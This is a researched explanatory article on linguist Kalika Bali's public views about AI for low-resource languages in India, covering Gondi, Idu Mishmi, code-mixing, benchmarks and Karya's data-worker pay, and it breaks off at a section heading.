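# Kalika Bali's public views on AI for the Global South

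## Kalika Bali's work and public appearances

Kalika Bali is an Indian linguist who works on speech and language technology at Microsoft Research India in Bengaluru. For more than two decades she has worked on computer systems for languages that the technology industry has mostly neglected, from Hindi to much smaller languages such as Gondi, which about three million people speak in central India. She often speaks in public about what artificial intelligence does and fails to do for people in the Global South, the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania.

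Bali told most of the story of how she became a linguist in *Podcast episode* (Potts and Kakne, 2022), a long interview for a Stanford University course. She took a first degree in chemistry, briefly tried journalism, and discovered linguistics while collecting an application form for her sister. She signed up for entrance exams in linguistics and ancient history. She took the linguistics exam in the morning, but the Delhi heat, in a building without electricity, put her off taking the other that afternoon. After her master's degree, she went to York for doctoral studies. She was by then a phonetician, a specialist in how people produce and hear speech sounds. She left York to teach at the University of the South Pacific in Fiji.

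A Belgian speech company that wanted to start work on Indian languages contacted her there, she told Microsoft Research's "Ideas" podcast in April 2024. Other companies followed, and then Microsoft Research, where she had spent "almost 18 years" by the time of the interview, so she joined in about 2006. In Belgium and London she had watched speech technology become a convenience for speakers of English, French and German. She thought it could matter more in India, because people who cannot read well can still talk. When she proposed to work on Hindi, India's largest language, colleagues asked why she didn't work on German instead, and journals and conferences had little interest in papers on Indian languages alone.

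Bali describes herself as "a linguist by training and a technologist by profession". She told Potts and Kakne that being a technologist had made her "very theory agnostic", meaning that she uses whatever part of linguistics helps her build what she is working on. Her current project is VeLLM, a platform that puts tools for many languages on top of a general-purpose AI model so that others can build applications for particular places and trades.

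Sources differ on Bali's job title, but Senior Principal Researcher is better supported than Principal Researcher. Her Microsoft Research staff profile, *Kalika Bali*, has "Principal Researcher" at the top and "Senior Principal Researcher" in the first-person text below it. BDA 2025's *Keynote Speakers*, from a conference at IIIT Bangalore, also uses the senior title. So does RegHorizon's *Kalika Bali*, but that speaker biography follows the staff profile so closely that it is hardly separate evidence.

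Bali gained recognition outside her field when TIME included her in *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023), the magazine's first list of its kind. The American Bazaar highlighted her among the people of Indian descent on the list, along with Manu Chopra. Chopra runs Karya, an Indian social enterprise that began at Microsoft Research India and pays mostly rural people for data work.

### Speech technology and large language models

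Most of Bali's arguments depend on a few technical facts. Speech recognition turns recorded speech into text, and text-to-speech reads text aloud in a synthetic voice. When she entered the field, engineers built both largely from rules. She first worked on articulatory synthesis, a kind of text-to-speech in which a program computes sound from a model of the vocal tract, including the tongue and lips. Someone has to write down how these move for each sound of the language, which is why a company in Belgium needed a phonetician.

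Statistical methods then took over. A hidden Markov model, for many years the standard tool in speech recognition, treats an utterance as a chain of sound units that the computer cannot observe directly, and works out which chain most probably produced the recording. The probabilities come from recorded and transcribed speech, so data replaced expertise as the scarce resource. Bali remembers the work as slow. Her teams had to obtain the data, then have people tag it for parts of speech and again for sentiment, before they could think of building anything.

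A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. In the basic form of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly so that the word that actually comes next would get a higher probability. Over billions of repetitions, the model gets good at continuing almost any text. Tasks such as answering a question or translating a sentence can take the form of continuing a text.

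How well an LLM handles Hindi depends on the text in its training data, because nobody programs in the grammar. Most of that text comes from the internet, where English dominates. This puts low-resource languages, which have too little digital text, recorded speech or labelled data to build technology easily, at a large disadvantage, however many people speak them. Patterns learned from one language help somewhat with others, so a model can be passable in a language that makes up little of its training data.

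Fine-tuning makes use of this by training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, to fit it to a language or task. The model keeps most of what it learned in the first, expensive round of training, so the small dataset only has to supply what is missing. Bali gave the example of Gondi, for which her team had no text-to-speech model, so they fine-tuned a Hindi one. She told Potts and Kakne that this worked, although Hindi is an Indo-Aryan language and Gondi a Dravidian one. She gave no figures for how well it worked. For some Indian languages, she said, a Spanish model does better than a Hindi one as a starting point. For speech, she attributed this to spelling, because Spanish letters match sounds almost one to one, as letters do in nearly all Indian languages. Word endings that mark gender, number and person can also make a European language other than English the better choice.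 Knowing the language families helps researchers up to a point, but after that they have to experiment.

Bali described a similar method for code-mixing, the use of two or more languages within one sentence. Developers train a model on plenty of text in both languages and add a little mixed text at the end. In 2022 she thought the results were very good, but said it was not yet clear whether a system could now work without identifying the language of each word.

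In *An AI for Bharat*, Bali (2026) describes a village health worker in Rajasthan who is worried about a newborn's weight, speaks into WhatsApp in Hindi and hears a spoken answer. A voice assistant like this typically needs speech recognition to transcribe the question, an LLM to compose a reply and text-to-speech to read it out. The assistant will work poorly if any of these components performs poorly in the user's language.

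### The public record

At a 2019 UNESCO conference for the International Year of Indigenous Languages, Bali spoke about how to evaluate speech data and technology for Indian languages (*Kalika Bali, Microsoft Research @UNESCO LT4ALL*). In the podcast *What ‘bhasha’ do you want to talk in?* (Bali and Choudhury, 2020), she and Monojit Choudhury, then her colleague at Microsoft, discussed code-mixing.

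Bali's best-known talk has two titles and two dates. She gave *Can language technology help language communities?* (Bali, 2020) at TEDxMICA, an independent event under TED's licence at the Indian business school MICA, whose archive dates the talk 29 April 2020. *The giant leaps in language technology* (Bali, 2021) reached a much larger audience when TED released the sixteen-minute talk on its daily podcast on 12 April 2021. The two are probably the same recording. Potts used the TEDx title for what he called her TED talk, and Bali spoke of the mail that arrived "when TED posted this", which suggests that TED had picked up the talk from elsewhere.

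Bali received a great deal of that mail, mostly from people around the world who wanted her to do something for their own languages, and she had to tell them she couldn't. Some of it was hate mail from people who asked why a Microsoft researcher was talking about technologies for low-resource languages at all. Bali mentioned this lightly, as the sort of trolling that people at her company get used to, and didn't go into the writers' reasons. They may have distrusted a large company's motives or thought the languages weren't worth the money. She also recalled that TED had required a written reference for every claim and proof of consent for every photograph, which makes the talk better sourced than most conference speeches.

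The two long interviews with full transcripts are the best evidence of her opinions. In the first, from May 2022, Potts and Kakne let her answer at length, and Potts pressed her. When he raised the worry that large models centralise power, she conceded that a small community which could once have built its own translation system might now wait a hundred years for a big company or university to do it. The interview predates ChatGPT, so her comments on LLMs concern systems of the generation of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The second is Microsoft Research's *Language technologies for everyone with Kalika Bali*, the "Ideas" episode of 11 April 2024, which has more on how she chooses and runs projects. The host, Gretchen Huizinga, asked what could go wrong with generative AI, but the tone is warm throughout and the series exists to present Microsoft's researchers.

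*An AI for Bharat*, published under Bali's own name in the India Today issue of 26 January 2026, is as good a source for her views as the transcripts and far more recent. She could choose her words more carefully in writing than a speaker can on a podcast.

According to Microsoft's description of the video *Nasscom Future Forge 2023*, Bali urged technology leaders at an Indian industry event to think about the culture, language and education of the people they serve, and warned that neglecting sustainability would hurt them later. Her own words are in the recording. Microsoft Research's video pages also list a 2024 session on LLMs at the Global IndiaAI Summit, where she talked with Amitabh Nag, the head of the Indian government's language programme, BHASHINI.

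Written summaries need more care because paraphrasing can introduce errors. AI Ireland's *E204 ‘Multilingual Innovation and AI’ with Microsoft’s Kalika Bali*, from July 2025, is useful for her recent interests, including technology that takes account of gender, and for how she uses AI to test ideas and draft routine emails. But the summary makes a minor error in saying that she set out to become a journalist. By her own account, she started with chemistry and turned briefly to journalism before linguistics. The abstract of her keynote at BDA 2025, on linguistic and cultural bias in AI, is probably her own text, as conference abstracts usually are, but it lists topics more than it argues for a position.

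The reports from the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026 are the weakest evidence. Khatter (2026), in *THE TALK*, summarised a panel on women and work that included Bali and five others, but attributed no statement to any of them. Khatter also called her a "Senior Research Specialist", a title that no other source gives her and that the same bulletin gives to a South African panellist in another session. Outlook India's *Caste A Social Reality In India, Yet Western AI Blind to It* paraphrases Bali's view on caste in a few sentences but never quotes her directly, so it is good evidence that she raised the subject but not of how she put it.

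Press features fall in between. A reporter from outside the company chooses the quotations, as Billy Perrigo did for TIME's 2023 cover story on Karya, which Microsoft Research's *News & features* lists among Bali's interviews. But these features can be less independent than they look. The same list includes an Economic Times article about Microsoft's work on disappearing languages and a feature from the company's own Microsoft Stories India. Both begin with the death in 2010 of the last speaker of Bo, a language of the Andaman Islands, so the newspaper may well have worked from Microsoft's material.

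| Date | Occasion | Publisher or host | What survives | Main theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | LT4ALL conference | UNESCO | Video | Evaluating speech technology for Indian languages |
| 29 April 2020 | TEDxMICA talk | MICA | Video | Language technology for underserved communities |
| 2 June 2020 | Podcast with Choudhury | Microsoft Research India | Recording | Code-mixing |
| 12 April 2021 | TED release | TED | Recording | Languages that speech technology leaves out |
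| 23 May 2022 | Potts and Kakne interview | Stanford University | Full transcript | Career, multilingual models, data work |
| 2023 | Nasscom Future Forge | Nasscom | Video, Microsoft's summary | Inclusivity and sustainability |
| 2023 | Cover story on Karya | TIME | Press feature | Data work and language barriers |
| 11 April 2024 | "Ideas" podcast | Microsoft Research | Full transcript | Research methods, generative AI |
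| 2024 | Global IndiaAI Summit | Indian government | Video | LLMs |
| July 2025 | AI Ireland podcast | AI Ireland | Audio, written summary | Data scarcity, gender, culture |
| 2025 | BDA 2025 keynote | IIIT Bangalore | Title and abstract | Multilingual and multicultural AI |
| 26 January 2026 | *An AI for Bharat* | India Today | Her own article | Whose language AI recognises |
| 16 February 2026 | Summit panel on women and work | India AI Impact Summit | Summary of the whole panel | Women's invisible labour in AI |
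| February 2026 | Summit remarks | India AI Impact Summit | Press paraphrase | Caste and Western AI models |

Bali has worked for Microsoft, which sells AI, throughout this period. Her own laboratory developed ASHABot, the assistant in her India Today article, and she names the laboratory there. Her employment is a reason to separate her statements from the company's, though not to doubt her sincerity. For example, according to a Microsoft Research video description, Karya employs rural Indians at twenty times the minimum wage, but Bali said on the company's podcast that the pay was "a little over" the minimum. Rates may differ between projects and years, but attributing the video description's figure to Bali would overstate hers nearly twentyfold.

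## Language as a barrier to technology

Bali's main argument is that language decides who can use technology. She has made it in pieces, across several interviews and talks, and it comes down to four claims:

1. Digital tools matter most to people who have the least access to services.
2. Many of these people can speak, but cannot read or type a language that the tools support.
3. AI models learn mostly from the internet, where English dominates.
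4. These people will therefore stay excluded unless someone deliberately builds for their languages.

In a 2022 Stanford interview with Potts and Kakne, Bali described isolated communities that lack information, education and healthcare. A tool that works by voice could do much more for them than for someone who lives near a clinic, a bank and a good school. But removing the language barrier helps only people who can get past the other barriers, and people with little access to services often have little access to phones too. On Microsoft Research's podcast, Bali pointed out that many Indian women may have no mobile number, so an app that asks for one shuts them out. She also told Potts and Kakne that a good Hindi model is no use to her if it can't run on small devices in places with poor infrastructure.

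In her India Today article, Bali wrote that language in India is "not a preference setting. It is a gatekeeper." A preference setting lets users choose among several languages that all work. India has 22 scheduled languages, the ones listed in its constitution, and hundreds of dialects, and speakers of most of them have no such choice. Bali added that language in India also marks identity and authority, so speaking the wrong one can do more than inconvenience a person.

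Figures for Indian languages support the claim about English. Bengali has more than 280 million speakers but makes up less than 0.1% of text on the web, according to *India's AI ambitions hinge on closing the country's vast language divide* (2026), a Bloomberg column in ThePrint. In *How AI is giving Indians the right to learn their own language*, Chandrasekhar (2026) put Hindi's share of web domains at 0.07% and reported that 98% of India's 886 million internet users access content in Indian languages. Chandrasekhar leads a translation platform and benefits if the gap looks wide, and "accessing content" may mean no more than watching a film. Still, demand for content in Indian languages clearly exceeds supply. Good models depend on online text, which Bali calls a chicken-and-egg problem.

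The last claim is the most open to dispute, because transfer between languages might make a general-purpose model good at Gondi even if nobody set out to do so. Bali's own work relies on such transfer, but she doesn't think it is enough. When Potts asked what would get other languages past mediocre performance, she named data, better evaluation and "intentional focus".

### Low-resource languages and Gondi

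Bali uses "low-resource" to describe the data available in a language, not its speakers, whose culture and language may be as rich as any. In her experience, the data is usually missing because society has marginalised the speakers in other ways, socially and economically. Low-resource languages can have many speakers or few. Gondi has about three million, more than Welsh, while Idu Mishmi, whose speakers asked her team for a dictionary, has fewer than 15,000.

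In *Deploying Language Technologies for Underserved Communities*, Bali, Choudhury and colleagues described Gondi as one of the least resourced languages in India. UNESCO classes it as vulnerable. The government often publishes its welfare schemes and forest laws in Hindi, so Gondi speakers may not know which benefits they can claim or what the law allows. Bali said that there are no books in Gondi, and asked how the next generation would learn the language. She probably meant schoolbooks, because an automatic summary of her TED talk mentions children's stories in Gondi that her team helped to produce.

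Her team responded with Adivasi Radio, a mobile app that offers news, videos and books. They built it with CGNet Swara, a voice-based news service for rural central India, and a technical institute in Naya Raipur. The app reads articles aloud in Gondi, using the team's fine-tuned Hindi system. According to the TED summary, users also translate Hindi text into Gondi, which produces the paired sentences that a machine translation system needs. This is a sensible approach to the chicken-and-egg problem, since people get something useful while they create the missing data. Microsoft says the team produced 60,000 pairs of Gondi and Hindi sentences, which led to a translation service.

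How much Gondi speakers gain from this depends on how many also know Hindi, because a Hindi app would serve bilingual speakers fairly well. Microsoft claims in its feature that very few Gondi speakers understand another language, but it cites no source and doesn't report how many people used the app.

Gondi was a central example in the TED talk. TED's description of the talk contrasts the world's thousands of languages with the "just over a hundred" that speech technology supports. Bali told Potts that she wanted to show how language technology can change people's lives, sometimes without state-of-the-art methods. According to the automatic summary, she also described a failure in Hindi, which has far more data than Gondi. Her team built VideoKheti, a tool that let farmers search for agricultural videos by voice. It worked poorly at first because the recordings had picked up the noise of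 night insects. The official farming vocabulary also differed from the words that women farmers used.

Missing words cause trouble in translation too. Shaastra, a magazine from IIT Madras, reported in 2026 on a community coordinator from the Ho tribe who was studying mushroom foraging. She could not find a translation model that included "gein", the Ho word for mushrooms.

### The 2020 study

Bali's figures on the world's languages come from a paper she co-wrote, *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). She and her colleagues sorted 2,485 languages by how much labelled and unlabelled data each had. They measured labelled data, which people have annotated for a task, by counting datasets in two large catalogues, and unlabelled data, which is plain text, by counting Wikipedia pages. They opened by comparing Dutch and Somali. By their figures,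 Dutch had 29 million native speakers, two million Wikipedia articles and 69 datasets, while Somali had 18 million native speakers, 5,500 articles and two datasets.

The languages fell into six classes, numbered 0 to 5. The counts are those of Joshi and colleagues:

| Class | Name | Data available | Languages | Share | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Virtually none | 2,191 | 88.17% | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
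| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Some text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 8.93% | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Navajo |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | A few labelled datasets | 19 | 0.76% | 300 million | Zulu, Konkani |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Much text, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.13% | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Cebuano |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Much text, a fair amount of labelled data | 18 | 0.72% | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
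| 5 | The Winners | Plenty of both | 7 | 0.28% | 2.5 billion | English, Japanese |

The study has six categories, with seven languages at the top, but in a spoken summary in 2024 Bali said it had five categories, with five languages at the top and more than half of the world's languages at the bottom. The slip is understandable, as the top class is number 5 and the paper's table gives five examples for each class. The automatic summary of the TED talk puts four languages at the top, and Microsoft's feature puts eight there. "More than half" is right but understates the result, since 88% of the sorted languages are in the bottom class. Microsoft's feature applies that 88% to all the world's languages, but the paper sorted only about a third of the roughly 7,000. The rest probably have even less data, so the true share is likely higher.

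The method is crude, as any method that covers thousands of languages has to be. It counts a small dataset the same as a large one, and its Wikipedia counts can mislead. Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, is in Class 3 largely because a computer program wrote nearly all of its Wikipedia articles. The rankings are more reliable at the extremes than in the middle, since no plausible change in the counting would move Warlpiri near English.

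Joshi and colleagues also examined grammar to see how far transfer between languages could go. A database of the world's languages sorts their grammatical traits into 1,139 categories, and 549 of these occurred in languages from the bottom three classes but in none from the top three. A model trained mainly on well-resourced languages would therefore have few examples of these traits in its training data. On a test of matching English sentences with their translations, the error rate was about 61% for Amharic, which has nine of the neglected traits, and 8% for Arabic, a related language that has none. However, Arabic also has far more data, which could explain the gap by itself. The study's other examples don't follow the pattern well: Breton, with seven neglected traits, had an error rate of 84%, and Kabyle, with eight, had 39%. The study makes a strong case that data is unequal, but a much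 weaker one that unusual grammar adds to the problem.

A language can have many speakers and still get little attention from researchers. Joshi and colleagues used data on authors and publications to estimate how focused a research community each language had. Hindi scored high, but Javanese, Igbo and Burmese scored low even though each has millions of speakers.

### Code-mixing

Collecting data for one language at a time misses code-mixing, the way many people combine languages when they talk, sometimes within a single word. Bali gave Potts and Kakne the example of "chaloing", which adds the English "-ing" to the Hindi "chalo" ("to walk", in her translation). She said that every Indian language mixes, often with English but also with whatever language dominates the area. She told Huizinga that, by some estimates, half the world speaks this way. She didn't say whose estimates these were,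 and the figure must depend on how much mixing a person must do to be counted.

Running a Hindi system and an English system side by side doesn't work when speakers mix the two languages within a sentence. If a speaker changes language between sentences, software could in principle send each sentence to the right system. When the change comes inside a sentence, each system recognises only some of the words, so neither can use the whole sentence to work out the meaning. Labelling every word by language helps, but not with words like "chaloing", which belongs to both. In chats and on social media, Indians also often write their languages in Roman letters, so the script no longer shows which language a word is in. Speech is harder still, because the software has to identify the language from sound alone.

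Speakers who mix languages switch at some points in a sentence and not at others, and some theorists treat the result almost as a language of its own. Bali's team used these grammatical patterns to build tools that generate plausible mixed sentences from ordinary sentences and their translations. Developers could then train models on mixed text without having to collect all of it from real speakers.

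Bali described a study in which a code-mixing chatbot delighted some people because it sounded so natural. Others disliked it, either because they thought a machine shouldn't pretend to be human or because they wanted it to speak "properly" and felt that mixing lowered the standard. She didn't say how many people took each view. Her team considered having the chatbot start in one language, add a little mixing and adjust to the user's response, but this was hard to implement, and in 2022 they were keeping to monolingual chatbots. The study is a useful check on her own argument because it shows that people don't always want a machine to talk the way they do, even when they can understand it.

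### How well models now handle Indian languages

In 2022 Bali said multilingual models worked "pretty okay" for some languages, but not for all of the hundred or more that their developers listed. She thought perhaps only the top 50 had test sets, so nobody would know how badly a model did in the others until people tried to use it. In 2024 she said code-mixing "might be an easier problem to solve right now", since generative models could draw on so many languages.

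Test sets are now less scarce. *IndicParam* (2025) has more than 13,000 questions in 11 Indian languages with little data. Of the models tested, which included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, only Gemini 2.5 averaged above 45%. The questions come from a national exam for university teachers, which normally offers four answers per question, so guessing would score about 25%.

The questions behind these poor scores are at graduate level and cover linguistics and literature. A person can speak fluent Gujarati without being able to answer them, so the scores don't show that the models fail at everyday conversation. The Bloomberg column reads too much into the benchmark when it cites a score of about 45% for GPT-5, almost certainly from this test, as a sign that AI struggles with Indian languages in general. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. Still, the results show that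 general progress hadn't been enough by then to make models reliable in these languages, which supports Bali's call for deliberate effort.

In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Singh (2026) tested three small open models on 5,674 questions in English, Hindi and Hinglish, the everyday mixture of the two. All three gave false answers substantially more often in Hindi and Hinglish than in English, even when asked about the same facts. Singh also trained probes, small programs that use a model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is false. Probes trained on only English or only Hindi still worked on Hinglish, scoring between 0.88 and 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

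These findings are fairly consistent with Bali's cautious optimism in 2024. The warning signs of a false answer are still detectable when Hindi and English are mixed, so a developer could catch many errors without collecting much Hinglish. But the answers are less reliable than in English. This is also true in plain Hindi, so the mixing may not be the main cause. The models tested have only seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones, and the Hinglish was synthetic, so real chat messages could be harder.

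Researchers have also begun to test for the Roman-script problem that Bali raised in 2022. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) is a benchmark of instructions that mix English with Indian languages in Roman letters. More tests exist than in 2022, but it is not always clear what a good score means, especially for speech. According to a column in ThePrint, the Indian company Sarvam AI released a new speech recognition test in April 2026, arguing that the standard measures can distort results for Indian languages. The columnist also complains that leading benchmarks differ on what counts as correct Bengali.

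### The economic case

Bali objects when people treat technology for small languages as a "feel-good" project. She says it is both necessary and economically viable, because some of these languages have millions of speakers. She cites Hindi as a precedent, recalling a time when nobody thought technology for it was worth the money either.

Hindi's success supports her argument. India is now second only to the United States in use of both ChatGPT and Claude, and companies have good reason to compete for speakers of its major languages. But Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, so an investor can infer little from its success about a much smaller language such as Gondi.

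The best available test is Adi Vaani, the Indian government's translator for tribal languages. The Ministry of Tribal Affairs launched it on 1 September 2025 with Gondi among its first four languages, and it now translates text in nine. After more than a year, it had about 35,000 Android downloads and 6,500 monthly users, according to a government factsheet reported in IANS's *AI-powered 'Adi Vaani' bridging digital divide for tribal communities* (2026). Even if all 6,500 monthly users spoke Gondi, they would be only about one in 460 Gondi speakers.

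Low use doesn't prove that there is no demand. The app is young, and people may not have heard of it, may not own a suitable phone or may find the translations poor. Its developers aim for 100,000 sentence pairs and 100 hours of recordings in each language. By October 2026 the state institutes had contributed about 1.39 million sentences across ten languages but only about 300 hours of speech, or roughly 30 hours per language if divided evenly among the same ten. If Bali is right that voice matters most to people who can't read, the app is weakest at speech, the feature they need most.

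Costs may support her position. A senior official said that Adi Vaani cost nearly a tenth as much as commercial platforms, according to Bureaucrats India's *Adi Vaani, India's first AI-powered tribal language translator, launched in beta*. But low costs don't guarantee a profit, and the usage figures give a company little reason to enter the market.

For now, the state does much of the deliberate building that Bali asks for. Bhashini, the government's main language platform, dates from 2022 and covers the 22 scheduled languages and some tribal ones. It powered a voice assistant in 11 languages at the 2025 Maha Kumbh, a Hindu pilgrimage, according to Governance Now's *How India uses AI in the field of culture and languages* (2026). Bhashini's head describes assembling the datasets as "stitching together by brute force", according to *AI's English Problem* (2026) by Kumar and Mukherjee, who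 advise Bhashini. Adi Vaani works with 13 of the 461 tribal languages that Vikaspedia's *Adi Vaani* counts in India. Bali would do better to argue for serving the rest on grounds of public need than on commercial grounds.

Speakers can also have economic reasons to move away from their own languages. Bali told Potts and Kakne that everybody wants to learn English, for good economic reasons. She thinks it would be wrong for people who read and write a prestigious language to tell others, "You have the burden to preserve your dialect." On this view, a Gondi speaker who prefers an English app has made a reasonable choice, and developers can't rely on loyalty to Gondi to bring them users. But the choice isn't entirely free while only English and a few other languages have good tools. Joshi and colleagues worried that this lack of technology could push speakers towards languages with better technology.

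## Communities, data workers and local researchers

A Gondi speaker may reasonably prefer an English app, so developers can't assume that a community wants technology in its own language, or know which technology it would want. Bali therefore argues for involving the community from the start. In *Designing Language Technologies for Social Good*, Mukhija, Choudhury and Bali (2021) complained that researchers mostly choose projects by their own expertise or from ad hoc surveys. They assumed that speakers know best what a technology is worth to them, and warned that pushing a tool in a minority language on someone who would rather use the majority language is both futile and overreaching.

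### Discover, design, develop, deploy

Bali and Choudhury turned this view into a four-step method, which Bali explained on Microsoft Research's podcast. In the first step, discover, researchers talk to people and watch how they work before choosing a project. Her team interviewed more than a hundred Indian teachers, found that lesson plans were a major burden, and built a tool to help with them. In the second step, design, the community helps to shape the system, including its architecture. The app that asks for a phone number fails at this step because some women don't have one and others may not feel safe giving theirs. The last two steps, develop and deploy, go together. The team builds something quickly, gives it to people to use, lets it fail and improves it.

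Letting a product fail is normal in the software industry, but a small community may not give researchers a second chance. An earlier paper by Bali's group, *Unsung Challenges of Building and Deploying Language Technologies* (Joshi, Barnes and colleagues, 2019), proposes a way to launch that could reduce this risk. Researchers would start with a few people from the community, work closely with them and give them a strong reason to adopt the technology. They would judge the result by its social and economic benefits rather than the system's accuracy.

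Discovery is hard because people can't easily ask for a technology they have never seen. Mukhija and colleagues addressed this with a technique from economics, in which researchers ask a person to rate several imaginary products. One might be a $100 spell checker in the person's own language that needs a keyboard, and another a $30 voice search in English. With enough ratings, the researchers can work out how much voice, language and price each matter to the person. This gives clearer answers than an open question about needs, but what people will pay also depends on how much money they have, so the method could understate what a poor community wants most.

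### The Idu Mishmi dictionary

Bali's favourite example of discovery is Idu Mishmi, a language of Arunachal Pradesh in India's far north-east. She put the number of speakers at under 15,000 in 2022, while Microsoft's feature on disappearing languages gives a figure of under 12,000. When the community approached her team, the researchers talked about what they could build, thinking of machine translation and speech recognition, but the speakers wanted a dictionary on their phones.

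They had good reasons, Bali told Potts and Kakne. The state government had just allowed primary schools to teach in Idu Mishmi, but the teachers had no written materials, and speech recognition wouldn't have provided any. Most speakers already had smartphones and used English or Hindi well, so they didn't need rescuing from digital exclusion. When outsiders promised technology that would change their lives, Bali said, they responded, "I don't want my life changed." They wanted other people to know that they and their language existed.

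Bali makes a different argument for Gondi, where language keeps people from information they need. Idu Mishmi speakers can already get information in Hindi, so the case for their dictionary rests on identity and schooling. The dictionary also shows the limits of asking a community what it wants, because speakers disagreed about how to write their language. They had been using Roman letters, which don't capture its tones, and only some of them supported a script that scholars had devised from the phonetic alphabet. Whoever builds a dictionary has to choose a script, and so may end up taking a side.

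Bali acknowledged that, for a researcher in her field, a dictionary app is "zero research". She defended it as a first step that keeps longer-term work possible, because without it the community would have "absolutely nothing" to build on. She can take that view more easily than most, because her laboratory expects its researchers to consider their effect on society as well as on science and Microsoft, whereas a doctoral student generally has to publish.

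Researchers get little credit even for writing about the problem. Bali and her colleagues described six dilemmas of language technology for social good in a paper for COMPASS, a 2022 conference made up mostly of specialists in human-computer interaction. The reviewers accepted it, but almost all asked whether her field didn't already think about these things, since they seemed fairly obvious.

### What Karya pays

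Communities also supply the data, and Bali thinks the industry treats the people who record it as invisible, while researchers publish papers and companies make money. Karya is her main example of a better way. Her colleague Vivek Seshadri started it in 2017, and Bali suggested using it to collect language data. It became independent of Microsoft in 2021.

TIME's 2023 cover story gives the fullest independent account of how Karya works. Local charities hand out access codes for its app to the people who need the money most. Karya adopted this system after it opened the app to everyone and the first hundred people to sign up were all men from a dominant caste. Workers read sentences aloud into a phone and receive the money within hours, with a 50% bonus once Karya has checked the recordings. Karya sells the data to companies, governments and universities. When it resells the data, all the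 revenue goes to the workers who made it, in proportion to their hours.

Bali says Karya pays "a little over" the minimum wage, while Microsoft gives a figure of 20 times the minimum in the description of the video *Karya is creating ethical AI datasets and lifting rural Indians from poverty*. Both can be true because they measure different things.

Bali's figure seems to describe a rule for the lowest pay. She had told Potts and Kakne in 2022 that each Indian state sets its own minimum wage and that Karya used a formula to price every task above it. The higher figure compares an actual rate, about $5 an hour for reading aloud, with a very low minimum. TIME called this rate nearly 20 times the Indian minimum, which implies a minimum of about 25 cents an hour. *Google and Microsoft bet on 27-year-old Stanford alum to make AI work* (The Star, 2023) gave the multiple as a ceiling, "as much as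 20 times". A comparison with local earnings is more useful. One villager TIME interviewed made 350 rupees for a day in the fields, so if that day lasted eight hours, Karya paid roughly ten times as much per hour.

The $5 hourly rate is well supported. TIME's reporter met a teacher who had earned 2,570 rupees, or $31.30, for around six hours of recording. Microsoft's *Village by village, creating the building blocks for AI tools*, published two months before Bali's podcast, describes a woman in Pune who had earned 2,000 rupees for about five hours. Bali's phrase therefore understated the rate by then, perhaps because she had the older formula in mind. The rate was still $5 in February 2026, with $10 for subtitling and up to $25 for the most technical work, according to NDTV, though the broadcaster was profiling Karya's chief executive ahead of its own event. For comparison, Business Today's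 *₹250 an hour to train AI* (2026) describes Indians who film themselves cooking or folding clothes to train robots, while Karya's basic rate is about 455 rupees an hour.

But the hourly rate says little about what people earn in total, because there isn't much work. The teacher had finished every task available on her project. Karya limits each person to $1,500, about a year's average income in India, and then gives the place to someone else, but in 2023 none of its 30,000 workers had reached the limit. Dividing the total wages by the number of workers shows how little most people receive:

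| Date | Workers | Total wages | Average per worker | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 30,000 | Nearly $800,000 | About $27 | TIME, from Karya |
| January 2026 | 134,565 | $3.2 million | About $24 | Karya |
| July 2026 | Over 200,000 | $4.42 million | At most $22 | Karya |

The later totals count everyone who has joined, including people who may not have started work, so active workers have earned more than these averages. But $22 is less than five hours' pay at $5 an hour. Karya has grown by reaching more people rather than giving each person more work. It tells workers from the start that the job is a supplement, and $22 can matter to someone who earns $4 a day. But it won't lift many people out of poverty, as Karya says it aims to do.

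Royalties could add to this without extra work. By 2023 Karya had paid $116,000 in royalties to about 4,000 people, or $29 each, slightly more than the average worker had earned in wages. But TIME's reporter met nobody who had received any. Royalties also depend on demand, so speakers of Hindi or Kannada are likely to gain more than speakers of a small tribal language whose data few companies want. Bali acknowledged that the idea doesn't suit a researcher who collects a little data for one project.

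Bali has called Karya's way of collecting data "the most ethical way possible". She uses Karya's data and was an unpaid member of its oversight board in 2023, so she isn't a neutral judge. She also argues for good pay on the practical ground that it improves the data. She told TIME that recordings from Karya typically had an error rate below 1%, which was almost never true of other data.

An outside audit would be stronger evidence than any of these statements. Sama, an outsourcing company with workers in Kenya, had also marketed itself as ethical. The research project Fairwork (2025) gave Sama's East African operations no points in its first assessment, and five out of ten in 2023 after Sama supplied more evidence and made 24 changes. Karya would easily pass Fairwork's test of paying the local minimum wage, but would struggle to meet its requirement for secure and continuous work.

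### Collecting data in Mundari

Collecting data for a language with almost nothing online, such as Mundari, takes more than recording it. About a million Munda people live in eastern India, where schools teach Hindi, Bengali and Odia but not Mundari. According to Microsoft, Bali's laboratory and IIT Kharagpur, an engineering institute, began in 2018 by studying what the community needed to keep the language alive. The first result was a vocabulary game for schoolchildren.

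The team then worked on machine translation. Community members translated Hindi sentences into Mundari by hand, and the researchers sped this up with a tool that suggests the next Mundari word as the translator types, as a phone keyboard does, but based on the Hindi sentence as well. For text-to-speech, two Mundari speakers read the translated sentences aloud in the Karya app. One was Meenakshi Munda, an anthropologist in Ranchi who had learned the language late because her parents lived in another state and didn't speak it at home. The app uploaded each recording with its text, and researchers could use the pairs to train a synthetic voice.

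Reusing the translated sentences for speech is efficient, because each one serves two technologies. But since every sentence starts in Hindi, the data may miss things that Mundari speakers talk about and Hindi speakers don't. Microsoft's writer says that the game "soon morphed into sophisticated technology projects", but doesn't say whether the community asked for them. The project ended up with translation and speech recognition, the two technologies that Idu Mishmi speakers turned researchers away from.

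### Women who work in secret

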